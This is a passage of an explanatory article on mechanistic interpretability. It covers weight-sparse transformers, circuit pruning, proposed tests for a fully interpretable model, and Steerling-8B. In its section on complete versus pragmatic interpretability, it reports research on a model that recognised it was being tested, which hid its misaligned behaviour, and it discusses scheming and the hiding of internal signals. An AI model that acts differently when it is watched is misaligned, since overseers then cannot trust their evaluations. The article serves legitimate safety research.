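# Criteria for a fully interpretable language model, and how far sparse-circuit models fall short

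## Transformers, sparse weights and circuits

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts these weights until the predictions are good, but an engineer can learn very little from reading them about why the model predicts what it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to recover the model's algorithm from its weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

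A weight-sparse transformer is a language model designed to make that job easier. During training, its designers force all but a small fraction of the weights to exactly zero, so that each part of the model has few connections to other parts, ideally few enough for a person to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained a series of such models on Python code at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, and other researchers have since used the models as a test bed.

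### Next-token prediction and loss

Transformers work on tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Gao and colleagues use a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, in which an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark is a single token. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

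The loss measures how good those probabilities are. At each position one looks up the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that really came next, and takes $-\ln p$. The average over a text of $N$ tokens is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.11 nats. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and assigning equal probability to all 2,048 tokens would give a loss of 7.6. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each intended to lower the loss.

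### What the parts read and write

Each token position in a transformer carries a vector, a list of numbers, from the first layer to the last. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for each vocabulary item, and every layer adds something to it. If $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, then

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

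where $a^{(i)}$ comes from the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ from its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). One coordinate of the vector is a residual channel. Most of the models of Gao and colleagues have 2,048 channels and eight layers, and handle 256 tokens at a time.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe the residual stream, which does no processing itself, as a communication channel. A block reads by taking weighted sums of the stream's channels and writes by adding its results to the stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

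Attention blocks move information between positions through attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes three short vectors, called the query, key and value. Each coordinate of these vectors is an attention channel. Suppose a story names a character in its first line and the name is needed again in its tenth. The query at the later position encodes what information is needed there, the key at the earlier position encodes what information is available there, and the value at the earlier position holds the content to carry over, here the name. The head multiplies the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j \le i$, channel by channel, and sums the products. A softmax turns these sums into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which determine how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The head then computes the weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ of the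 values and writes it to the stream through a further matrix.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It contains many neurons, and each neuron computes

$$h = \mathrm{GELU}\Big(\sum_c w_c x_c + b\Big)$$

from the channels $x_c$ it reads. GELU is a curve that lets large positive values through almost unchanged and flattens negative ones to nearly zero, so the neuron is active only when the pattern in its input weights $w_c$ is present strongly enough. It then adds a multiple of $h$ to each channel it writes to. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into logits.

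Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning which token tends to follow which. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Everything beyond that has to come from attention heads and neurons.

### Why dense models are hard to read

In a dense model, where almost all weights are nonzero, every neuron reads from and writes to every channel. The number of connections is a problem, but a worse one is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context.

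The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a property that an input may or may not have. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity, with each feature absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

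Representing five features in two dimensions causes interference. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so a feature at full strength also looks like each of its two neighbours at 31 per cent strength. It looks like the two far corners at minus 81 per cent, but the network's nonlinearity cuts off negative values, and a small negative bias can remove the 31 per cent as well. Serious confusion arises only when features occur together. With five independent features, two or more coincide on about 8 per cent of inputs at 90 per cent sparsity and about 26 per cent at 80 per cent sparsity. Either coordinate, examined alone as one would examine a neuron, responds to at least four of the five features.

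Larger spaces have far more room for this. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues therefore suggest that an ordinary network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser one, though they say it is unclear how far results from toy networks carry over to real ones. If the results do carry over, rare features should overlap most, because they are seldom active together and so interfere little. That would make open-ended text harder to explain, since rare features presumably make up much of its content.

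Another difficulty is that the individual channels of a dense model's residual stream need not mean anything. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would make the same predictions using different channels. In an MLP, by contrast, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Researchers call coordinates that encourage this alignment a privileged basis.

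One response is to look for better units after training. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reports decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, each a weighted combination of neurons. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few features at a time. Gao and colleagues object that circuits found this way may partly reflect the chosen abstraction, and that they skip over computations nobody fully understands.

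Some researchers doubt that neurons are such poor units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied subject-verb agreement ("The parents are", "The parent is") in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model. About 200 MLP neurons accounted almost perfectly for the model's preference between the two verb forms, a circuit as small as one built from autoencoder features. This is partly because of where the neurons were measured. Circuits built from activations inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's output channels.

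This is good evidence that few neurons matter for one grammatical choice, but weak evidence of what those neurons do in other text. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports polysemantic neurons in current open-source models. Weights have the same problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

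### Training with most weights at zero

If a dense network is a compressed version of a larger sparse one, one could try to train the sparse one directly. This is roughly the idea behind Gao and colleagues' work. They make the model wide, so that it has many neurons and channels, and cap the number of nonzero weights. A neuron that connects to only a few channels can't easily spread one concept over many of them. According to OpenAI's plain-language account, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in an ordinary network has thousands of connections, and the aim is to reduce this to a few dozen.

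The architecture is close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In each training step, the model predicts tokens on a batch of code, and AdamW, a standard optimiser, uses the loss to update every weight, as in ordinary training. The procedure then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero before the next step. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries, and the rule also covers biases and token embeddings.

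Gao and colleagues keep the gradients and the optimiser's running averages for all weights, including those set to zero, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its update is large enough to displace a weight that was kept. Training therefore selects the connections and sets their values at the same time.

The sparse models start out fully dense, and the permitted number of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training until it reaches the target. Gao and colleagues call this annealing, and found that spreading it over 80 per cent of training worked better for their largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end of training.

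One detail that matters for explaining the whole model is that every neuron and attention channel must keep at least four nonzero weights. The rule is meant to stop neurons from going dead, but Gao and colleagues suspect that it also keeps some irrelevant neurons alive, which could make a randomly chosen neuron look messier than it otherwise would.

There is also a mild limit on activations, the values that nodes take while the model runs. At each location, such as the neurons of an MLP block, the model keeps the largest quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero. This applies to what blocks read from and write to the residual stream. It does not apply to the stream itself, whose channels are rarely exactly zero. (Models that limit the active channels directly are a different design.)

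Gao and colleagues' "weight-sparse" models also have one dense component, a bigram table of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, or about 4.2 million entries. The row for the latest token goes directly into the logits, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise which token tends to follow which. The justification for including the table is that it has a very simple meaning.

Sparse weights also make it sensible to study individual residual channels. A dense model's channels are arbitrary because they can be rotated freely, but rotating a sparse weight matrix generally fills it with nonzero entries.

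### Nodes, edges and pruning

With so few connections left, drawing the model as a graph of its smallest parts is practical. Gao and colleagues define a node as an individual neuron, an attention channel, a read from a residual channel or a write to one. An edge connects two nodes and is a nonzero entry in a weight matrix.

The smallest possible MLP circuit has 3 nodes and 2 edges. Suppose one neuron reads channel 5 and writes to channel 9. The nodes are the read from channel 5, the neuron's activation after the GELU, and the write to channel 9. The edges are the weight into the neuron and the weight out of it. If a later layer reads channel 9, that read is a new node, even though the channel is the same. Multiplying a query channel by a key channel adds no edge because the multiplication has no weight of its own.

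Even a sparse model has far too many edges to take in at once, so Gao and colleagues look at one small task at a time. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in Python. In one, the model has to continue a loop header with "in" if the loop began with "for", and with a colon if it began with "while". For each task, they prune the model, searching for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task well enough, and what remains is the task circuit.

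Pruning requires a way to switch a node off, or ablate it. Zero ablation replaces the node's value with 0, while mean ablation replaces it with the node's average over some body of text. The results can be quite different. If a node always has the value 3 and later parts of the model rely on it as a fixed offset, zero ablation removes the offset and may do a lot of damage, but mean ablation changes nothing because the average is also 3. Gao and colleagues found nearly the same situation in a circuit that closes quotation marks, where one query channel seemed to be constant. Fixing the channel at a constant raised the loss on the training distribution by 0.000026 nats per token, while zeroing it raised the loss by 0.000147, more than five times as much. Both numbers are small because they are averages over all tokens, and few tokens close a string. Arora and colleagues warn that zero ablation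 can also push a model into states that it never enters on real text.

Gao and colleagues prune with mean ablation, taking the averages over the whole pretraining distribution. This is stricter than averaging over the task's own prompts. An average over only loop headers would still carry the information that the text is a loop header, so the circuit would not have to compute it.

The search itself is another round of training, in which the model's weights stay fixed. Each node $i$ gets a number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1 and a switch $\sigma(\tau_i)$, which is 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. With $\bar{x}_i$ for the node's average value, the pruned model uses

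$$\tilde{x}_i = \sigma(\tau_i)\,x_i + \big(1-\sigma(\tau_i)\big)\,\bar{x}_i$$

in place of $x_i$. The optimiser then adjusts all the $\tau_i$ to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for every switch that is on. A hard switch gives an optimiser nothing to work with, since a tiny change in $\tau_i$ almost never changes the output. The usual trick, which Gao and colleagues adopt, is to run the model with hard switches but compute the gradients as if each switch were a smooth S-shaped curve.

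A final search finds how many nodes the circuit needs to reach a target loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the correct token. Before measuring the loss, the procedure rescales and shifts the circuit's logits, because pruned models tend to be badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues say they are unsure whether this step is justified in general.

Gao and colleagues apply each switch to all prompts of the task and all token positions, so a node is either in the circuit or out of it, and the circuit is a claim about the whole task. Arora and colleagues instead count the same neuron at two positions as two nodes, and they allow the connections to change from one input to the next. Gao and colleagues' main measure of a model's interpretability is the geometric mean of the number of edges in its circuits over the 20 tasks. By that measure, sparse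 models do much better than dense ones of equal loss, but they need much more computing power.

### A fully interpretable model

Leo Gao announced the sparse-circuit work on the forum LessWrong in a post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025). The post describes a long-term plan to go beyond small circuits for 20 tasks and scale the method up to "a fully interpretable moderate-sized model". His example of moderate size is GPT-3, OpenAI's 96-layer model from 2020. He argues that a full account of a system at that level could greatly help in developing a general theory of cognition. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post, one of the sparse-circuit researchers gives a nearer target, an interpretable GPT-1.

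It is much less clear how anyone would know that a model was fully interpretable. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and a score over 20 chosen tasks leaves out whatever else the model does when it predicts ordinary code. OpenAI concedes that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much less readable than those in the published circuits, and that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of understanding its author can think of. The post also admits that the field has no "watertight definition" of full understanding, though its author does not regard this as the bottleneck for now.

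One reader argued in the comments that the goal may be unattainable. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about the model, the reader said, that person has to take in all of the model's detail, because a hidden structure anywhere could make the answer wrong. The objection is stronger if one person must understand the whole model than if many people, or programs, could check a written account piece by piece. The researchers who set the goal have not said which they mean by "fully interpretable", or what test a finished model would have to pass.

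## Three tests for calling a model fully interpretable

A document that fully explains a language model should cover every part of the model. A computer that follows the document should predict text as well as the model does. The document should also be short enough for people to work with. The label test, the loss test and the length test state these three requirements precisely.

### Labels, loss and length

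A model passes the label test if every node and every edge has a label and every label survives an attempt to refute it. "Active inside a string that began with a double quotation mark" is a usable label for a neuron, because anyone can collect strings and check it. "Involved in syntax" is too vague to refute, because almost any behaviour would fit it. The labelled share, the fraction of nodes or edges whose labels pass, must be 100 per cent.

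The idea comes largely from research on image-recognition networks. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah describes such a network as circuits made of features and the weights between them. A feature is typically a neuron that detects something one can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) makes a more general demand, which he calls decomposability, that each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive explanation. He warns that such explanations can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also receives facts such as old age or a weak immune system. Edge labels in a transformer are fragile in the same way, because the effect of adding 2 to a residual channel depends on what other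 nodes have added there.

For the loss test, one runs the explanation in place of the model's own parts and compares the two on open-ended text:

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{explanation}} - L_{\text{model}}$$

The excess loss is the explanation's loss minus the intact model's loss. If the intact model has a loss of 1.50 nats and the explanation has a loss of 1.62, the excess is 0.12 nats, so the explanation typically gives the right token a probability about 11 per cent lower. This test comes from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers check a claim about a network by intervening on it. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes two versions. One replaces activations with values simulated from their explanations. The other uses causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable. In both, the researcher checks whether the model's performance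 falls.

The length test concerns description length, the number of words or bits needed to write out the full explanation. It reflects an older preference in machine learning for small models. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He notes that this fits the common view that sparse linear models, in which most coefficients are zero, are easier to interpret than dense ones. Work on weight-sparse transformers relies on a similar intuition. "Reasonable time" is subjective, but Lipton thinks human capacity is limited enough that the disagreement may span only several orders of magnitude.

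He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work of making one prediction. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endpoints, yet each prediction takes only 20 questions. A person could check one prediction in a minute but could never check the whole tree.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable too, but this doesn't follow from Lipton's wording. Someone could work through a three-neuron network with pencil and paper without knowing what any of the numbers stand for, so even a small model needs labels to be decomposable.

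The three tests together are not an agreed standard. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* has metrics for labels and loss, and counts simpler circuits as progress, but sets no limit on the length of a whole explanation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) list five conditions for an interpretable model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, none about length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the field's standards are "still evolving", and propose their own evaluation framework with five dimensions. Lipton complained a decade earlier that interpretability had no formal technical meaning.

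### Four hard cases

Each test is easy to pass if one ignores the others.

| Explanation | Every part labelled | Loss reproduced | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weight file | No | Yes, exactly | No |
| A complete lookup table | Yes | Yes, exactly | No |
| "It predicts likely words" | No | No | Yes |
| The source program of a Tracr model | Yes | Yes, on its own task | Yes |

A full interpretation of a model must do more than reproduce its loss. The model's weight file has zero excess loss, because running the file is the same as running the model, and it lists every edge. But it doesn't explain what any of those edges is for.

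Now suppose that a model simply is a table. For every possible text there is a row with the probabilities of the next token. Each row has a perfect label ("after exactly these tokens, give these probabilities"), and running the table gives the model's loss because the table is the model. The trouble is its size. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and a context of 256, the sizes that Gao and colleagues use, the number of full-length contexts is

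$$2048^{256} = 2^{2816} \approx 10^{848}$$

The bigram table inside the weight-sparse models is the same kind of object, with a context of one token and only 2,048 rows. With three tokens of context, it would have 8.6 billion rows. Each row would be as clear as before, but nobody could read them all. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules in general, that a person can't work out a model's decision by thought alone when it has a very large number of simple rules. Lipton goes further and suggests that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

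A smaller table can also pass the loss test without explaining the model. If the test uses one million tokens of text, a table with one row for each context in that text needs at most one million rows. It reproduces the loss exactly but contains no predictions for any other context. The test text therefore has to be text that whoever writes the explanation hasn't seen.

The explanation "It predicts likely words" is true of any competent language model. It contains no labels for nodes or edges, and a computer can't run it because it doesn't specify any probabilities. A program given only this sentence could only assign every token the same probability, for a loss of 7.6 nats with this vocabulary. A person would do better, but only by using their own knowledge of which words are likely. Real labels can also rely on the reader's knowledge. "Active on the names of politicians" is short partly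 because the reader already knows many politicians, and a complete explanation would have to include a list of the names or a way of producing it.

The last case passes all three tests. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to transformer parts. Operations on one position at a time become MLP blocks, and operations that collect information from several positions become attention heads. Each variable in the program has dimensions of the residual stream reserved for it, so the labels already exist when the compiler produces the weights.

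One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream, of which 12 dimensions hold the input, and two steps fully describe its computation. First, an MLP block sets one of the two remaining dimensions to 1 wherever the token is x. An attention head then averages that dimension over the tokens so far and writes the result to the last dimension.

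But this model was not trained on text and can't predict it. Lindner and colleagues think researchers will likely never compile a full language model this way, since someone would first have to write the program, and nobody has that program. A claim of full interpretability should therefore include how well the model predicts text, because otherwise a trivial model could qualify.

Lindner and colleagues also found that a little training can make a perfect explanation inaccurate. They took a model compiled from a program that sorts numbers and trained a single matrix to compress its residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The training penalised wrong answers and departures from the original model's layer outputs. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where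 1 would mean the same direction. The original model stored each token's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. The source program still gave the right outputs, but its labels no longer described the model. An explanation can therefore match a model's outputs without matching its computation, so faithfulness needs separate tests.

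### When a part acts and what it computes

Many labels describe only when a node is active. Suppose a neuron reads channel 5, which is 1 after an opening double quotation mark, and channel 8, which is 1 after the closing mark. The weights are 4 and −4, and the bias is −2. Between the two marks, the neuron's input is 2 and its output is about 1.95. Before the opening mark and after the closing one, its input is −2 and its output is nearly zero. The neuron adds three times its output to channel 9, which a later layer uses to make a closing quotation mark more likely.

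The label "active inside a double-quoted string" is correct for this neuron, but it would also be correct for another neuron that is active at exactly the same positions because it reads a channel that tracks whether the number of quotation marks so far is odd. The two neurons do different calculations and would make different mistakes on unusual code. The label also doesn't describe what the neuron's output does to later layers. The label test therefore has to include edges, and simulating activations from labels is weaker evidence than it may look. Someone can predict from the text when every neuron in a late layer will be active without knowing how earlier layers produce those activations.

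A fully interpretable model also needs an explanation that covers every layer, from the tokens to the logits, on any text the model might see. A task circuit explains only one behaviour, such as how a model continues a loop header. A sparse autoencoder typically describes the activations in one layer without explaining how earlier layers produced them.

Explanations of single behaviours may not combine into an explanation of the whole model. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether one could cover all the relevant data with small regions, have a valid explanation for each region, and still have no global explanation. This could happen if a node needs one label in loop headers and another in comments. One could combine the labels with a rule for when each applies, but with enough regions the result would resemble a lookup table.

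### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a model of that name, with eight billion parameters, as the first inherently interpretable language model. It fills in masked tokens in blocks, where an ordinary language model predicts one next token at a time. The interpretable part comes at the end. An ordinary transformer turns its final hidden state $h$ directly into logits. Steerling-8B first rewrites $h$ as a sum:

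$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for about 33,000 known concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine", for which Guide Labs supplied names and training labels. Each vector is weighted by how strongly the model detects its concept. The term $\hat{u}$ is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered in training, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The logit of a token $y$ is the dot product of $\bar{h}$ with $W_y$, the final matrix's row of weights for $y$. Because this step is linear, the logit is also the sum of the dot products of $W_y$ with $\hat{k}$, $\hat{u}$ and $\varepsilon$.

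Guide Labs says that every prediction decomposes exactly into contributions from individual concepts. This is true if the residual counts as one more term, because the residual is whatever remains after subtracting $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$ from $h$. The split would therefore be exact for any choice of $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$. In two dimensions, for example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $W_y = (3, -1)$, the logit is 5. With $\hat{k} = (1, 0)$ and $\hat{u} = (0, 2)$, the residual is $(1, -1)$ and the contributions are 3, −2 and 4. Replacing $\hat{k}$ with an arbitrary vector, such as $(-4, 7)$, changes the residual to $(6, -8)$ and the contributions to −19, −2 and 26, which still add up to 5. Any transformer with a linear final step also allows an exact split, channel by channel, and Steerling-8B adds names for some of the terms.

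Madsen and colleagues warn in their technical report on the model that the residual could absorb most of the prediction, leaving a decomposition that is exact but explains almost nothing. To discourage this, they randomly drop the residual during training and add losses that tie the known concepts to their annotations. Guide Labs reports that over 84 per cent of the contribution to predictions on held-out text comes through the concept module, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the model uses its concepts, but the 84 per cent figure includes the discovered concepts, which start out without names, so it doesn't measure the share that comes from labelled concepts.

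A concept can encode more than its name describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The split of the logit would correctly predict the effect of turning the concept down, but the name would be incomplete. Their human study can't show whether the names are complete, because the raters judged them against characteristic words and not against the model's computation.

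The larger gap is in the layers that come before the concepts. The model computes the strength of each known concept as $\sigma(f(h))$, where $f$ is a small network and $h$ is the output of all the transformer layers. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes the calculation as attention and an MLP in their usual form, followed by the concepts. According to Madsen and colleagues, the concept module holds 4 per cent of the parameters. If "Mediterranean cuisine" raises the logit of "olive" by 2, a user can see that, but how the layers detected that concept in the preceding text is as obscure as in a dense model. Steerling-8B can also show which input tokens mattered, by masking each one and measuring the change in the logit, but this doesn't show how the model used them.

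Steerling-8B is far from fully interpretable by the label test, since the neurons and attention heads below the concept module have no labels. Madsen and colleagues write that their guarantee covers specified questions about an output, not every neuron or attention head. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the Guide Labs blog post that accompanies the report, calls the model "not a fully transparent model". It goes further than the published sparse circuits in one respect, because its explanations are available for any output and not only for selected tasks, but those explanations begin very late in the computation.

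### Complete or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about whether complete understanding is the right goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that it is. He compares experiments on a model's behaviour to debugging a program with print statements. Each gives only a few bits of information, and the results can be misleading. Mechanistic understanding would be more like a debugger, which shows a programmer many wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this matters most when competing hypotheses are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, such as whether a model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing cooperative). He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail on them without warning.

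Gao cites the shrinking size of circuits as evidence that the goal is approachable. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and left out the MLPs. The weight-sparse models need about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the older work explained an existing model while his team trained new ones to be readable.

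Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites disappointing progress, by the team and by others, and recommends choosing a concrete safety problem and measuring success on it. Its main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers derived a vector associated with that recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate rose to roughly 8 per cent, a result they obtained without labels for most of the model.

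The example supports the pragmatic case, but it also shows a drawback of partial understanding. The vector only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so nobody knows what the rate would have been without that awareness.

Google DeepMind researchers also question how much a loss test can show. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and tracked how closely these reproduced a model's activations. They write that a perfect score would have been wonderful but seemed highly unrealistic, and they couldn't say how much it helped to reduce the error without eliminating it. They had also predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false. An explanation that leaves some excess loss presents the same difficulty, because the missing fraction might be noise or the behaviour that matters most for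 safety.

A commenter on Gao's post argues that the pragmatic approach is limited because it usually finds an internal signal of bad behaviour and optimises against it, which rewards hiding the signal. Complete understanding might let engineers correct the cause instead. A later forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, adds that comparing interpretability with simpler methods on benchmarks rewards higher scores, whether or not understanding improves. Another commenter on Gao's post doubts that near-complete understanding would be robust in practice. Networks show self-repair, in which other parts compensate when a researcher disables one, so an important part can look useless in an experiment. Google DeepMind cites self-repair as one reason it thinks complete reverse engineering is far off. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that Nanda sees no path to deeply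 and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

Inefficiency is a further objection, and it applies directly to sparse models. Google DeepMind sees some progress on models built to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable systems. Gao accepts that his method can't scale that far by itself. He hopes that by fully understanding a small model, researchers would find recurring patterns that make the next one easier to explain, so they could use what they learned from an interpretable GPT-1 to build an interpretable GPT-2.

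## What weight-sparse circuits explain on chosen tasks

The most detailed evidence that people can interpret a weight-sparse transformer comes from the circuits Gao and colleagues extracted for 20 tasks, each a two-way choice in Python. They kept the tasks simple and unambiguous.

### Twenty tasks and a 16-fold difference

Some of the tasks depend on a single nearby word, such as predicting a colon after `else` and a condition after `elif`. Others depend on text further back. In one, the model must decide whether a program should open a file for reading or for writing, given only the file's name. In another, the model sees a series of lines of the form `self.x = x` and must copy the next variable name after the equals sign. In a third, it must continue a loop over one variable with `range` and a loop over two with `enumerate`.

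The prompts come in pairs that differ as little as possible. In the task about quotation marks, the two prompts differ only in whether the string opens with a single or a double mark. A circuit that gets both right must therefore carry that information from the opening mark to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues ran the pruning procedure 256 times for each combination of model and task, tuning its settings as they went. The early runs were generally poor and the later ones much better. A better search might find a smaller circuit, so each reported circuit size is an upper limit. The method also takes a lot of computation, even for one narrow behaviour.

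The main result comes from comparing a sparse model with a dense model that has about the same pretraining loss, so the two predict ordinary code about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits needed about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's to reach any given task loss. Allowing more edges could make the circuits arbitrarily accurate.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of units. The pruning works on individual residual channels, which are arbitrary in a dense model, so a mechanism that would be compact in other coordinates can look large. The comparison shows that sparse models have smaller circuits in the units people would read, but not that a dense model's computation is 16 times more complicated however it is described.

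It also matters whether circuits shrink by more than the model as a whole. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this in image-recognition transformers by removing 70 or 90 per cent of the weights after ordinary training. The circuits then had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but the whole network had shrunk by roughly as much, so the circuits' share of the remaining weights did not fall. Because the experiment pruned trained vision models, it provides little direct evidence about language models that are sparse from early in training. It is still a reason to report a circuit's share of the model as well as its size. A smaller circuit is easier to read even if its share stays the same, but only a falling share would suggest that the model had separated its tasks from one another.

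Gao and colleagues also switched off the nodes in a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuit is therefore necessary for the task. It is also sufficient, since it works when everything else is fixed at its average. This rules out the possibility that pruning had found a spare mechanism while the model relied on a different one.

The deletion test does not show that the nodes serve only this task. Cutting the main power cable to a house turns off the kitchen light, but that cable also powers the rest of the house. Finding out what else a node does requires looking at other text.

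### Closing a string

Circuit size is only a stand-in for understanding, so Gao and colleagues also worked out by hand how three circuits function, in two of their models. They picked these three because they looked simple. Each took about a researcher-day, including removing unnecessary nodes that pruning had left in and testing the description by overwriting a node's value to see how the output changed.

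The simplest circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In the prompts, the string is a function argument, as in `print("hello")`, so the opening token is `('` or `("` and the closing token is `')` or `")`.

Two neurons in the first MLP block read the opening token. One is positive for both single and double quotation marks, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type. In layer 10 (this model has more than the usual eight layers), an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so from every position the head attends to any earlier opening quotation mark.

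Suppose the product of query and key is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The softmax then gives the opening mark an attention weight of

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + 20} \approx \frac{2981}{3001} \approx 0.99$$

If the type channel holds +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +0.99 or −0.99. A positive output raises the logit of the double closing mark, and a negative output raises the logit of the single one.

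The published diagram shows the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues say they are confident that the model closes strings this way on the task's prompts. They also found that some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning across the whole training distribution. The best example is a channel that the attention head writes to. Its value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings, but the researchers say they picked this node because it was unusually clean.

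The task is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only strings whose opening quotation mark follows a bracket. In `name = "hello"`, no bracket precedes the quotation mark, so the opening token is different. Gao and colleagues avoided such cases because the tokeniser splits bare quotation marks in several ways. These cases are common in ordinary Python, so a complete explanation would require knowing whether the same two neurons also handle them or the model has a separate mechanism.

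### Counting brackets

The next task is to predict whether a list closes with one square bracket or two. A flat list such as `[1, 2, 3` needs one, and the last row of a nested list such as `[[1, 2, 3` needs two. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

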